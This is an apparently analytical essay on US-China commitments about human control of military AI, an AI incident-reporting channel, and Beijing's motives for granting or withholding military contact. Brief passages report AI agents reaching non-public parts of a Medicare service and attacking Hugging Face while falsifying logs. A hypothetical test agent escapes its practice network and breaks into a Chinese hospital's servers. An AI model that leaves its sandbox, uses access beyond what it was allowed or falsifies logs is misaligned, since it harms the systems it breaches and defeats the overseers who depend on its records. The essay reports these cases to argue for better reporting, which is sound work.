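Suppose a commander orders his forces to destroy the missile launchers along a stretch of coast, and software can find the launchers in drone video. He could approve the campaign once and let armed drones choose and strike launchers for two days. He could require an officer to confirm each strike. Or he could let the drones strike on their own while an officer watches and can halt them. All three arrangements involve a person, and a government could describe any of them as human control.

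The arrangements for human control differ most when the enemy jams the radio link. If an officer has to confirm each strike, the drones stop firing. If the commander approved the whole campaign, they carry on as ordered. If the officer only had the power to halt them, they also carry on, and he can no longer stop them. Jamming is normal in modern war, so a definition of human control that ignores it covers only the easy cases.

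Confirming each strike can also mean very little. An officer who must decide on 600 proposed targets in a ten-hour shift has one minute for each. Whether that is enough depends on what he can see and whether he has reason to doubt the software.

"Major" has the opposite problem, because it may exclude the cases that matter most. Large operations already take weeks of planning by many people. A single drone firing on a coastguard ship near Taiwan would be a tiny operation, but it could start a war. If the pledge covers only major operations, it will do least to prevent inadvertent escalation. Bessent's broader phrase, "any military decisions", would cover the drone, but it would also cover the automatic guns that protect warships.

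The Lima sentence is clearer, though it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would allow AI to detect a supposed missile launch, estimate where the missiles will land and recommend a response, as long as a president with ten minutes to choose made the decision himself. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration had gone further on the American side, promising to keep a person in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use.

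An article from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that the two countries should look for red lines both can accept. One might be that no government goes on alert because of an AI warning unless a second, independent source confirms it.

### What each country's own rules allow

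The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" allows the level to vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

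Such a weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. The two-day drone campaign could meet all these conditions. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, so it would not cover a military AI agent that broke into a foreign computer network.

The directive is a policy that a defence secretary can rewrite. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgment in the use of military AI, and that Congress has not passed them. On 30 September, five days after Xi left the White House, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

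China has stated a position on autonomous weapons but appears to have published no equivalent of the directive. In 2018 it told UN talks in Geneva that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. It listed five characteristics of these weapons: they are lethal, act without human control for the whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. Analysts usually take this to mean that a weapon must meet all five conditions, so a swarm of drones with an off switch would fall outside the proposed ban. A 2022 Chinese paper divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones on similar lines.

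Neither country's public position therefore requires a person to confirm each strike. China's would be met if a person could stop the machine, and the American one could be met if a person approved a limited campaign. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi could both have endorsed human control without either military having to change anything.

The United States and China have shown the same preference for general language in multilateral texts. In 2019 both joined the consensus at the Geneva talks on eleven guiding principles, including one that keeps humans responsible for decisions on the use of weapons. Both endorsed the call to action at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in February 2023. Later that year the United States gathered signatures for its own political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 countries have joined, but not China.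 At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the summit's text, but neither the United States nor China did.

The Seoul blueprint covered "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions, nearly the same wording as the American review of 2022. China declined the blueprint, then accepted the shorter sentence in Lima two months later. Beijing did not publicly cite the blueprint's wording as its reason for declining, but the sequence suggests that it was willing to promise human control only of the final decision.

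### What outsiders can check

A satellite photo can show a drone on an airfield, but not whether it needs an officer's approval before it fires. Spies may learn commanders' orders, but a software update could let an aircraft that waited for approval in the morning choose its own targets in the afternoon. Wreckage might reveal what the software could do, but probably not which setting the crew had chosen.

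The nuclear pledge is easier to believe than a pledge about targeting, though no easier to verify. Very few people take part in a decision to use nuclear weapons, and leaders who already want to keep that decision for themselves would gain little by cheating.

A targeting pledge would cover thousands of decisions by junior officers, and each approval takes time. An army that secretly dropped the approvals might gain an advantage in the first hours of a war, and its rival, fearing this, would have a reason to drop them too. Both countries keep the Lima pledge mostly out of self-interest, but a targeting pledge would need checks that nobody can yet carry out.

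The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial remedy in 2013. Each military would keep a sealed record of every engagement and deposit a digital fingerprint of it with an international body. If a rival complained about a strike, the body could request the record and use the fingerprint to detect any tampering. The record could show that an officer had pressed the button, but not whether the officer had considered the decision. Washington and Beijing are far from accepting any such system.

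### What a working incident channel needs

A promise to warn is easier to judge, since the other side either receives the warning or doesn't. Chinese experts describe the danger much as Bessent does. A speaker in a June 2026 report from Tsinghua CISS said that a rival could easily misinterpret an AI-enabled cyber incident as intentional escalation. But the governments have not said who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident, or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

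The information has to come from companies first, because governments do not run most of the tests that go wrong. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The existing rules don't fit together well. A California law in force since January 2026 gives the largest AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cyber incident. The Chinese rules apply to the victim of an attack, while the California law applies to the company whose model caused it.

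The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be to require a warning. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. In the Australian case, an OpenAI model entered parts of a Medicare statistics service that were not open to the public, and OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Such an incident would require a warning under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold might overwhelm officials with minor notices, but a high one would leave the channel unused for years, with staff who had no experience of using it.

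Those staff need to understand what they are reading. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials at the 2024 Geneva talks. That may be acceptable when discussing principles, but a diplomat on duty at night can't judge whether server records are plausible. The staff should also stay in place through a change of government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after the American presidential transition, mainly because of who had staffed it.

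Rules on disclosure may be the hardest to agree on. Trump said in September that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", CBS News reported. A useful warning could leave out the model's name and how the company trained it, but it would have to identify the affected network and explain how the agent got in. If the agent exploited an unknown software flaw, the explanation would reveal the flaw to a rival's hackers. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information. The governments could also agree not to treat a warning as an admission of guilt, because a company that expects sanctions or a lawsuit will want its lawyers to review the warning first.

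Finally, the receiving office has to reply. A minimum procedure might require it to acknowledge a message within 30 minutes, name a technical contact within two hours, and send updates at fixed intervals until both sides agree that the incident is over. Sisson adds that both leaders should be told quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

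### A hospital case, hour by hour

Chan's example of a reportable incident is an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking skill on a practice network, and a configuration error lets the agent reach the internet. It breaks into the servers of a hospital group in the Chinese city of Chengdu and treats them as part of the exercise. In this example, the governments have set up the channel with only the September wording to guide them, and the times below are invented.

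| Time since the failure | What happens | What the September terms leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours (9 a.m. in Chengdu) | Staff lose access to patient records and laboratory results, and send ambulances elsewhere | Whether an event counts as an AI incident before anyone knows that AI caused it |
| 1 hour | The hospital group reports the failure to the Chinese authorities | Whether Beijing should tell Washington about an attack on itself |
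| 5 hours (1 a.m. in Washington) | Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to rented servers in the United States | Whether Beijing may use the channel to ask a question, and who answers at night |
| 14 hours (7 a.m. in California) | Engineers discover that the agent has left its practice network, and stop it | Whether the company has to tell its government |
| 18 hours | The engineers match the addresses to a hospital and call a federal agency | Which agency is responsible, and whether the harm is serious enough to pass on |
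| 21 hours | Officials argue over whether to reveal the software flaw that the agent used | What a warning has to contain |
| 24 hours | The warning reaches Beijing | How soon Beijing must reply, and whether it may retaliate in the meantime |

By the time the warning arrives, Beijing has known for 19 hours that the attack came from American servers. Chinese officials may already have told Xi that the United States is attacking hospitals.

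Under the rules described above, the case could go differently. At hour 5 a Chinese duty officer sends the server addresses over the channel. His American counterpart acknowledges them and calls the firm that rents out the servers, which identifies the customer. The company stops the agent at hour 7, and an explanation reaches Beijing at hour 8. Beijing spends three hours in doubt instead of 19, and the agent has seven fewer hours to do damage.

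The improvement comes from Beijing's question, because the victim of such an accident will often know about it before the government that ought to give the warning. Bessent has described the channel only as a way for either side to alert the other, so the staff would need explicit permission to ask. Engineers may need even longer than the 14 hours in this example. An attack on the AI platform Hugging Face ended on 13 July 2026, but OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report.

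Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation. Server records alone would be weak evidence, because VOA notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had falsified logs. Washington could announce exactly when the company would shut the agent down, and Chinese engineers could watch the traffic stop. That would prove the Americans had found the source, but not that nobody had ordered the attack. An offer to help restore the patient records would be better evidence of an accident, because a deliberate attacker would rarely want to repair the damage.

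### How a loose agreement could gain substance

It may be unreasonable to expect all this from a ten-week-old agreement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. Sisson, who expected no breakthrough in November, said even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation.

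Nuclear accidents offer a precedent. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents that might spread radiation across borders. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not publicly announce it until two days later, after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a binding convention on early notification that drew on the guidelines.

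The convention requires each government to name a contact point, include specified details in any notice, and answer requests for more information. Its threshold is still loose, since it applies to a release that could be significant for another country's radiological safety. The United States and China are both parties. The early, loosely worded guidelines gave negotiators something to build on when a disaster made them willing. But the guidelines did not produce a prompt warning from Moscow, and a similar AI agreement might fail its first real test in the same way.

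A scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina suggests steps the two countries could take without waiting for a disaster, including talks on terminology and joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. Officials who rehearsed a case like the hospital one would quickly learn which rules they lacked. Other signs of progress would be named offices at each end, a test message, and a published definition of "incident", even one as loose as the 1986 threshold.

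For the military pledge, the document to watch is the action plan that the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up. If it contains the same sentence on military AI in both languages, Bessent's claim will have become a shared commitment. A published PLA rule comparable to the Pentagon's directive would go further, because outsiders could then see what each military requires of its own officers. The best evidence that the incident channel works would be a warning about an embarrassing accident that the other side had not yet noticed. A government that sent one would be accepting embarrassment now to give its rival more reason to believe the next warning.

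## Whether Beijing treats American requests as leverage

Beijing has repeatedly cut off military contact to punish Washington, but there is little public evidence that it restores contact in exchange for concessions. Bargaining is one of at least five motives that could explain Chinese refusals, and some of the others would lead Beijing to refuse even if Washington offered concessions. Chinese officials, officers and scholars give differing explanations.

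### What Chinese officials say

The Chinese defence ministry made its best-known objection to hotlines in 2021, after reports that Lloyd Austin had tried and failed three times to arrange talks with Xu Qiliang. According to Haenle, Senior Colonel Tan Kefei, a ministry spokesman, said that Washington should not claim to want a hotline while it "keeps boosting its military presence" in the Asia-Pacific. His point was that American forces near China had created the danger that Washington now wanted China's help in managing.

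The ministry kept to this theme all year. It told the Americans to show "sincerity" about communication (Wong, *China tells US to ‘walk the talk’ to improve dialogue between militaries*). At a press conference on 27 May, Tan condemned "select and exclusive alliances" (Tate, *Chinese MND warns US Indo-Pacific strategy will ‘only create antagonism and chaos’*). In August he said that a healthy military relationship would benefit both countries, but that Washington first had to respect China's core interests (Zhao, 2021, *US urged to respect China's core interests*).

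Qin Gang, then foreign minister, went further on 7 March 2023, a month after the balloon incident, saying that American talk of guardrails really meant that China should not respond "in words or action" when others slander or attack it (Qin 2023, *Foreign Minister Qin Gang Meets the Press*). If Washington did not brake, he added, "no amount of guardrails can prevent derailing". He kept the phrase "genuine guardrails" for the three joint communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982, the founding documents of the relationship, which Beijing reads as limiting what the United States may do for Taiwan. So both governments could endorse guardrails for different reasons, since Washington wants to stop a collision from spreading, while Qin wanted to stop the American conduct that he thought would cause one.

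Chinese officials rarely reject military contact outright, but they attach conditions to it. Wu Qian, another defence ministry spokesman, has said the relationship must not violate China's "sovereignty, dignity and core interests", according to South China Morning Post's *China’s PLA open to good relations with US military*. Tan has said Beijing is willing to communicate but has "red lines", The Jerusalem Post reported. Washington could never prove that it had met conditions this broad, so Beijing can decide when contact resumes. In 2023 the Chinese embassy in Washington was more specific, demanding an end to American sanctions, according to South China Morning Post's *China spells out ‘obstacles’ to resuming high-level military talks with the US*.

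The tone can change quickly when the presidents want it to. After Austin met Dong Jun in Singapore in 2024, Beijing called the talks "positive, practical and constructive", according to DW's *US, China seek guardrails as Taiwan tensions persist* (2024).

### Officers and scholars on military contact

Many in the PLA seem to worry that guardrails embolden American patrols. In *The U.S.-China Crisis Waiting to Happen* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Kurt Campbell, a former White House official, writes that Chinese officers think a code of conduct would give the United States a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

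A member of a Google Groups mailing list reposted this essay on 6 October 2025, and the copy credits Foreign Affairs and Campbell. Foreign Affairs had probably published it only days earlier, since Campbell refers to a congressional visit to Beijing that September as "last month". Campbell spent years asking Beijing for these arrangements, so he knows the refusals firsthand, but he is describing what he believes Chinese officers think, and he quotes none of them by name.

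Chinese writings support him on the main point. The political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro examined more than 100 authoritative Chinese sources to explain why Beijing keeps its military opaque. She found arguments that openness raises the risk of war when power is shifting between two countries, and that it gives the opponent operational advantages. Campbell adds that Beijing has also worried about status, fearing that agreements with Washington would formalize its military inferiority. In the early 2000s it avoided measures modelled on Soviet-era agreements because they would have made China look like a new Soviet Union. Even friendly visits could backfire. After American officers took Chinese guests to watch tank training at Fort Hood in Texas, a Chinese officer called it an attempt to intimidate them.

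Other Chinese experts want more contact. Yang Yi, a former head of strategic studies at China's National Defence University, called for high-level exchanges to "dispel doubts between the two armies", according to Haenle. The several Chinese experts Haenle talked to in 2021 were split. Some saw operational talks as endorsing American patrols, and some thought that reducing uncertainty would work against the PLA. He linked the growing preference for deterrence to Chinese confidence in missiles that could destroy American ships.

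Wang Jisi, a prominent international relations scholar at Peking University, argued in an essay with the American scholar David Lampton that accidental war had become a greater danger than deliberate conflict, according to Sinica Podcast's *Edge of Ruin*. Nelson Wong, vice-president of a strategic studies centre in Shanghai, told Kommersant that Washington demands transparency from China while remaining opaque itself. He still wants crisis mechanisms, provided they are balanced.

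### Scholars who favour AI talks

Several Chinese scholars who write about AI for foreign readers favour talks with Washington. They don't set policy, and their institutes have reason to present China as cooperative, but their proposals are specific enough to be worth examining.

Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Tsinghua University centre whose work on nuclear red lines came up earlier. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), Xiao writes that from China's perspective, American export controls and investment limits look like an attempt to contain its AI development and deny it a legitimate right to progress. Xiao still wants the two governments to keep official channels open "even in times of crisis", and believes that rebuilding basic trust is the only viable way forward. The Cold War record, however, suggests that trust matters less than being able to check a rival's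 messages.

Tsinghua and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial expert talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* They also say that Trump and Xi agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026, four months before the talks in New York. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese contributor who supports AI talks, proposes inviting Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle on nuclear weapons, and later extending it to other strategic systems. But he advises against "rushing into substantive military dialogues" and sees more room for talks on civilian matters.

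The most practical proposal comes from Qi Haotian, an associate professor at Peking University. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, wants the two countries to limit an incident channel to establishing the facts. Officials would use it to find out whether an anomaly is real, whether someone has faked it and whether it is spreading. They would leave blame for later. Each message would follow a short template:

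- when the event happened and which sector it affected;
- how confident the sender is about the source;
- any signs that someone has forged the evidence;
- what the sender has done to contain it.

In the hospital example, Beijing could have sent such a message at hour five without accusing anyone. Qi also concedes that recognising a common risk may not stop two suspicious rivals from provoking each other.

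### Five explanations and what each predicts

Most of the explanations for Chinese conduct predict that Beijing will sometimes refuse to talk, so refusals alone can't distinguish between them. They differ on what would lead Beijing to resume contact and which kinds of contact it would resist most.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not | Evidence that fits | Evidence that does not |
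|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining leverage | Any valuable concession brings contact back, even one unrelated to the quarrel | Contact returned around summits | Contact also returned after arms-sale disputes in which Beijing had won nothing |
| Deterrence through uncertainty | Beijing resists measures that make its forces near Taiwan easier to predict, whatever the offer, and accepts others | Regional commanders' calls were the last to resume in 2024 | Beijing accepted encounter rules in 2014 and 2015 |
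| Fear of a trap | Beijing refuses limits that Washington drafts but accepts similar ones in a text it has shaped | China declined the American declaration on military AI while promoting human control itself | The Lima pledge followed public American urging |
| A command system that needs political approval | Calls fail in the first hours even when Beijing would gain by talking, while scheduled meetings go ahead | The 12-hour silence after the 2001 collision | Beijing has refused calls publicly and given reasons |
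| Causes before communications | Contact returns only when Washington changes the conduct that Beijing objects to | Tan's and Qin's statements | Contact returned in 2023 while American patrols and arms sales continued |

When Beijing has suspended contact since 1999, it has nearly always asked Washington to undo the act that offended it, by cancelling a sale, lifting sanctions or apologising. There is no public sign that it offered to restore the calls between commanders in return for lower tariffs. This suggests that Beijing is not simply trading contact for concessions. If it were, it should accept concessions of any kind.

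The dispute over American sanctions on Li Shangfu is a good test of whether Beijing treats American requests as leverage. Washington kept the sanctions, Beijing replaced Li for unrelated reasons, and his successor met Austin in 2024 without an American concession. Beijing had refused only a formal meeting between Li and Austin, who shook hands at a conference dinner in Singapore in June 2023. A formal meeting might have looked like accepting the sanctions, which may explain the refusal better than bargaining does.

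Taiwan News reported that China and Singapore announced a defence hotline in the same week that Li declined the meeting. Singapore doesn't patrol the Chinese coast, so Beijing gave up no deterrence by agreeing. This fits the view that Beijing objects to reassuring American forces in particular. But it is also consistent with Beijing using talks as leverage, since it wanted little from Singapore and so had little to gain by withholding a hotline.

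Mastro's argument that vulnerability makes a rising power secretive is worse at explaining change over time. It implies that China should become more open as it grows stronger. Campbell saw the reverse up to 2025. Beijing's 2026 announcement that the two militaries would sign a crisis memorandum could be the start of greater openness. But if the memorandum covers only close encounters, it would reveal almost nothing new about Chinese plans for Taiwan.

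Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" American diplomatic initiatives that would restrict a capability "as being a trap". Unlike a government that prefers ambiguity, one that fears a trap could still welcome rules it had helped to write. China's record on military AI fits Sullivan's account well. Beijing stayed out of the American declaration of 2023 and the Seoul blueprint, but it promotes human control in its own initiative. It later accepted an AI incident channel, which limits nobody's capabilities. The Lima pledge did limit a capability on paper, but it only ruled out something Beijing was unlikely to do.

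A concession can fail to reassure a suspicious rival. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a closed-door simulation in the 2010s in which the American players moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines to reassure the Chinese players. The Chinese players thought the carrier had moved to a better position from which to attack.

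**The command system.** Passey argues that nobody in the PLA will answer a call without the Communist Party's authorisation, because officers fear departing from its line. Campbell similarly argues that the party guards its authority most closely in a crisis. This would explain unanswered calls better than deliberate decisions to cut off contact. Someone with authority chose which contacts to cancel in August 2022, and Wei Fenghe's refusal in February 2023 came with an official reason. Passey's claim is also too strong as it stands, since Chinese officers did talk in 2009 and 2020.

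The remedy depends on why Beijing does not answer. If it doesn't want to, a better procedure will achieve little. But if duty officers are afraid to speak, Xi could authorise them in advance to acknowledge a message and pass it on, without having to say anything about Chinese policy.

Beijing has not stuck to Tan and Qin's rule that causes come first. In October 2023, Chinese reports said the Pentagon would send an official to a defence forum in China, and the two militaries appeared to be restarting dialogue despite their disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea (Fortune, 2023). The two countries' top officers talked that December. A week later, Wu accused the United States of a "Cold War mindset" for strengthening its forces in the region (TimesLIVE, 2023). Tan had made much the same complaint in 2021, but this time it did not stop the talks.

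Chinese officials may sincerely believe that American patrols cause the danger and still find it useful to talk. Addressing "causes first" seems to be both Beijing's preference and a reason it can give when it has decided, for whatever motive, not to pick up the telephone.

### The best evidence for leverage and against it

Beijing's public cancellations are the best evidence that it treats American requests as leverage. In August 2022, three days after Nancy Pelosi landed in Taiwan, it announced that it was cutting a list of contacts that American officials had called essential. It later agreed, at a summit with Biden, to restore them. Beijing may also have gained prestige in return. Fortune noted that the defence forum the Pentagon was expected to attend aimed to raise China's standing as a global power.

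Security experts in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* took Wei's refusal of Austin's call after the balloon incident as evidence that the two sides understand crisis management differently. Americans treat a call as a way to manage a crisis, while Beijing often treats it as a benefit that depends on good behaviour. A government that thinks this way will withhold contact when it is angry, whether or not it wants a concession.

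The timing of the restorations is weaker evidence of leverage than it looks. If only Xi can order the PLA to resume contact, he is likely to do so when he meets the American president. Contact would then be likely to return around summits whether or not Beijing was using it as leverage. A restoration soon after an American concession, with no summit near it, would be much better evidence that Beijing had traded contact for the concession.

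The argument that Beijing would treat American requests on AI as leverage rests partly on past negotiations. The Los Angeles Times describes how Beijing has won easier terms by presenting itself as the weaker party, citing its entry into the World Trade Organization and its cyber talks with the Obama administration. China could now say that it trails in AI and ask for chips before it discusses safety, much as its delegates turned to export controls in Geneva. But the claim that the earlier agreements disadvantaged American companies is a judgment Washington made in hindsight, and the WTO negotiations were about trade terms to begin with.

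The agreements of 2024 and 2026 are evidence against the view that Beijing treats American requests as leverage. Beijing accepted the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, and later the AI Dialogue and the incident channel, without any announced relief from technology restrictions. It might have received something in private or hoped for something later, but a government that wanted to trade these promises for concessions would normally have asked for the concessions before announcing the promises.

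In the bargaining model, which uses invented numbers, Washington could learn Beijing's motive by no longer asking for a channel, though it would find that hard to do deliberately. On AI, Washington more or less did this by accident when it let the dialogue lapse. Beijing still went on proposing AI cooperation elsewhere in 2025. That suggests it wanted more from AI diplomacy than American concessions, perhaps influence over the rules, recognition as an equal or safer AI.

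China is plausibly interested in AI safety, but that interest is hard to separate from its other motives. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026), Audrye Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, suspect that Beijing's international engagement on AI has been "more performative than substantive". They also show that China regulates AI heavily at home. Under one standard, developers are to sample 4,000 items from any body of training data and reject the source if more than 5 per cent contain "illegal and negative" information, a category that includes material the Communist Party finds politically inconvenient.

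A model could pass this test and still break into a hospital's servers. Much of what Beijing calls AI safety protects the party's control over information and has no bearing on the danger that an incident channel addresses. But Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that the two governments share some aims, such as keeping AI from terrorists and cybercriminals, and Tsinghua's scholars name the same dangers. Beijing could have a real interest in preventing them, which the channel would serve.

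Beijing may also be in no hurry to bargain. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) says that China is strengthening its long-term position and is not seeking breakthroughs with Trump. QOSHE's *America Has Lost Its Leverage Over China* (2026), published the week Trump travelled to Beijing, argues that the advantage in the relationship has moved to China. If both are right, Beijing could sign modest agreements without asking for anything in return and save its demands for talks on chips or Taiwan.

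### Washington's own use of dialogue

The United States has withheld contact too. Campbell recalls that Washington suspended military exchanges in 1989 after the Chinese army attacked protesters around Tiananmen Square. In February 2023 Antony Blinken was due in Beijing to begin the guardrail talks that Biden and Xi had agreed on in Bali, but Washington called off the trip when the balloon appeared. The Strategist's *The importance of guardrails in US–China relations* (2023) argued that Blinken might have done better to go.

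Blinken's decision to cancel his visit closely resembles what Beijing does. Washington responded to a Chinese offence by calling off a meeting just when a conversation might have helped. A day later, American officials were dismayed that Wei would not take Austin's call. The two cases aren't quite equal, because Blinken had spoken to Wang Yi by telephone and a visit is less urgent than a crisis call. But a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington also treats high-level contact as a reward.

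A request for talks can be a tactic. During Trump's first term, American officials set a place for China at arms control talks with Russia in Vienna, although China had not agreed to come. Beijing called it "US performance art", according to Susan Thornton's commentary for the Stimson Center. Inviting a country that is sure to decline makes that country look irresponsible and requires nothing of the inviter. Washington had more serious reasons for requesting hotlines, but Beijing has some grounds for checking whether a particular American proposal is sincere.

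In 2026 the Trump administration was calling arms sales to Taiwan a "bargaining chip", according to ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*. Randy Schriver, a Pentagon official in Trump's first term, thinks this breaks the Taiwan Relations Act, the 1979 law that commits Washington to help Taiwan defend itself. Beijing suspended many military exchanges over arms sales in 2008 and 2010, and its defence minister declined to meet Austin over them in November 2024, but Washington announced no change in response. If Washington now puts the sales up for negotiation, Chinese officials may decide that pressure works. Trade probably has more to do with the American shift than the hotlines do, but Chinese officials could reach that conclusion whatever the cause.

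American experts also recommend AI governance as a way to stay ahead. Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to join the international bodies that write AI standards, because otherwise Chinese rules could shut American companies out of foreign markets. They count 505 Chinese proposals to two international standards organisations in 2025. Their advice may be sound, but its purpose is competitive. Xiao, writing from Beijing, points to an American AI plan that openly refers to "winning the AI race". Sullivan may be right that Chinese officials see traps everywhere, but some Americans do hope that rules will preserve their country's lead.

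The suspicion that American requests are leverage makes more sense for a standards dispute than for the AI incident channel. A notice that an American model has attacked a Chinese hospital would not help American companies sell anything and would probably harm them. Bessent's proposal to exchange testing methods falls between the two, because each side would learn something about how the other builds its systems.

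### Whether American faith in guardrails is misplaced

Passey, the most direct critic, calls the discussion of better communication with the PLA "political theater" and says that American officials drew the wrong lesson from the 2001 collision. The two capitals already had a line, and Chinese officials did not answer, so on this view building more lines would not solve the problem. The 2023 RealClearWorld commentary attributes the trouble to both governments' unwillingness to compromise on core issues.

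Ely Ratner, who ran Indo-Pacific policy at the Pentagon under Biden, argues in *The Fault Lines in China's Power* (Foreign Affairs, 10 June 2026) that Beijing spent years working out where it could put the most pressure on Washington, while the United States was not ready to exploit the worries of China's leaders. In the text republished by Opinión Global, he lists "respecting guardrails" among the habits of successive administrations, alongside building up the military and gathering allies, and judges the whole approach insufficient against China. For Ratner, the pressure that Washington didn't apply is a more serious problem with guardrails than unanswered calls.

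Haenle replies to the first kind of critic that the officials at each end often lacked authority to negotiate, and that in 2001 the leaders themselves had to step in. He thinks this fault should be corrected. Passey nearly agrees, since he also prefers open lines of communication to closed ones, but he still objects that better communication won't change China's strategic calculations over Taiwan or the South China Sea. That is true, but guardrails are meant to deal with accidents, and few of their defenders claim they can do more.

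Campbell accepts almost all of the critics' evidence. He thinks Beijing sees a benefit in poor military ties and that American efforts may fail. He still wants Washington to keep pushing, because Moscow and Washington built their hotline only after the Cuban crisis and he would rather not need another crisis to make progress. People outside the United States want guardrails too. Wang Jisi shares the fear of accidental war, and Australia's foreign minister called it "in all the world's interests" for Beijing to accept Biden's overtures, according to Asia Society's *Beijing’s rejection of “guardrails” in relations with the United States*.

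The defenders answer Ratner that pressure also has drawbacks. The War on the Rocks essay argues that strategic competition has become an end in itself, without agreement on what stable relationship it should produce. It notes that the 2026 American defence strategy disclaims any wish to "strangle" or "humiliate" China, yet calls for a strong military line along the islands from Korea to Southeast Asia. The essay recommends mutual reassurance and lasting agreements, which is closer to Qin's demand that Washington address the causes than to Bessent's channel.

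Faith in guardrails would be misplaced if Washington had made concessions to get them, taken risks because of them, or held back from something it should have done. The public record shows few concessions. Pelosi visited Taiwan against Beijing's warnings while the president had a working line to Xi, but nobody has produced evidence that the line encouraged her. Ratner's charge that Washington was too restrained is harder to dismiss, since decisions not to act leave little evidence. The critics therefore have a good case that Washington expected too much of Chinese officers in a crisis, but a weaker one that it lost much by asking for guardrails.

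## What happened to the talks when technology restrictions tightened

Washington began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Since then, neither government has publicly cut a military or AI channel over a technology restriction. When Beijing explained why it refused contact, it cited Taiwan, the balloon or American sanctions on its defence minister. The one possible exception is the round of AI talks promised for November 2026, as there is still no public sign that it has taken place.

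The talks may have survived because both governments keep them separate from the technology contest. But Washington may also have held back restrictions to keep Beijing calm, which would be a bigger concession than any it ever made for a hotline.

### Two timelines, 2022 to 2026

The US controls of 7 October 2022 covered the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Beijing had suspended military contacts two months earlier, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so the chip controls can't have caused the best-known break in the talks. Beijing formally responded to the controls that December with a complaint to the World Trade Organization.

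Washington has tightened the controls several times since, mostly to close gaps. In October 2023, for example, BIS barred exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

China has responded mainly by restricting exports of minerals that American chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023, and in December 2024 it banned exports of both metals and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it imposed export controls on seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, and it broadened the controls that October, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

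The table pairs the main measures with the talks closest to them.

| When | Technology measure | Nearest talks | Did either government publicly link them? | Was a channel cut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Biden and Xi meet in Bali five weeks later | No | No; Beijing had already cut contacts over Taiwan |
| July 2023 | China requires licences for gallium and germanium | US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen arrives in Beijing three days later | No | No |
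| October 2023 | US closes gaps in its 2022 controls | Woodside summit four weeks later restores military contact | No | No |
| May 2024 | US announces higher tariffs on Chinese chips and electric cars | AI talks in Geneva on the same day | Chinese delegates raised American technology restrictions | No, but no second round followed until 2026 |
| December 2024 | US widens chip controls; China bans three minerals a day later | Lima pledge on nuclear weapons two weeks earlier | No | No |
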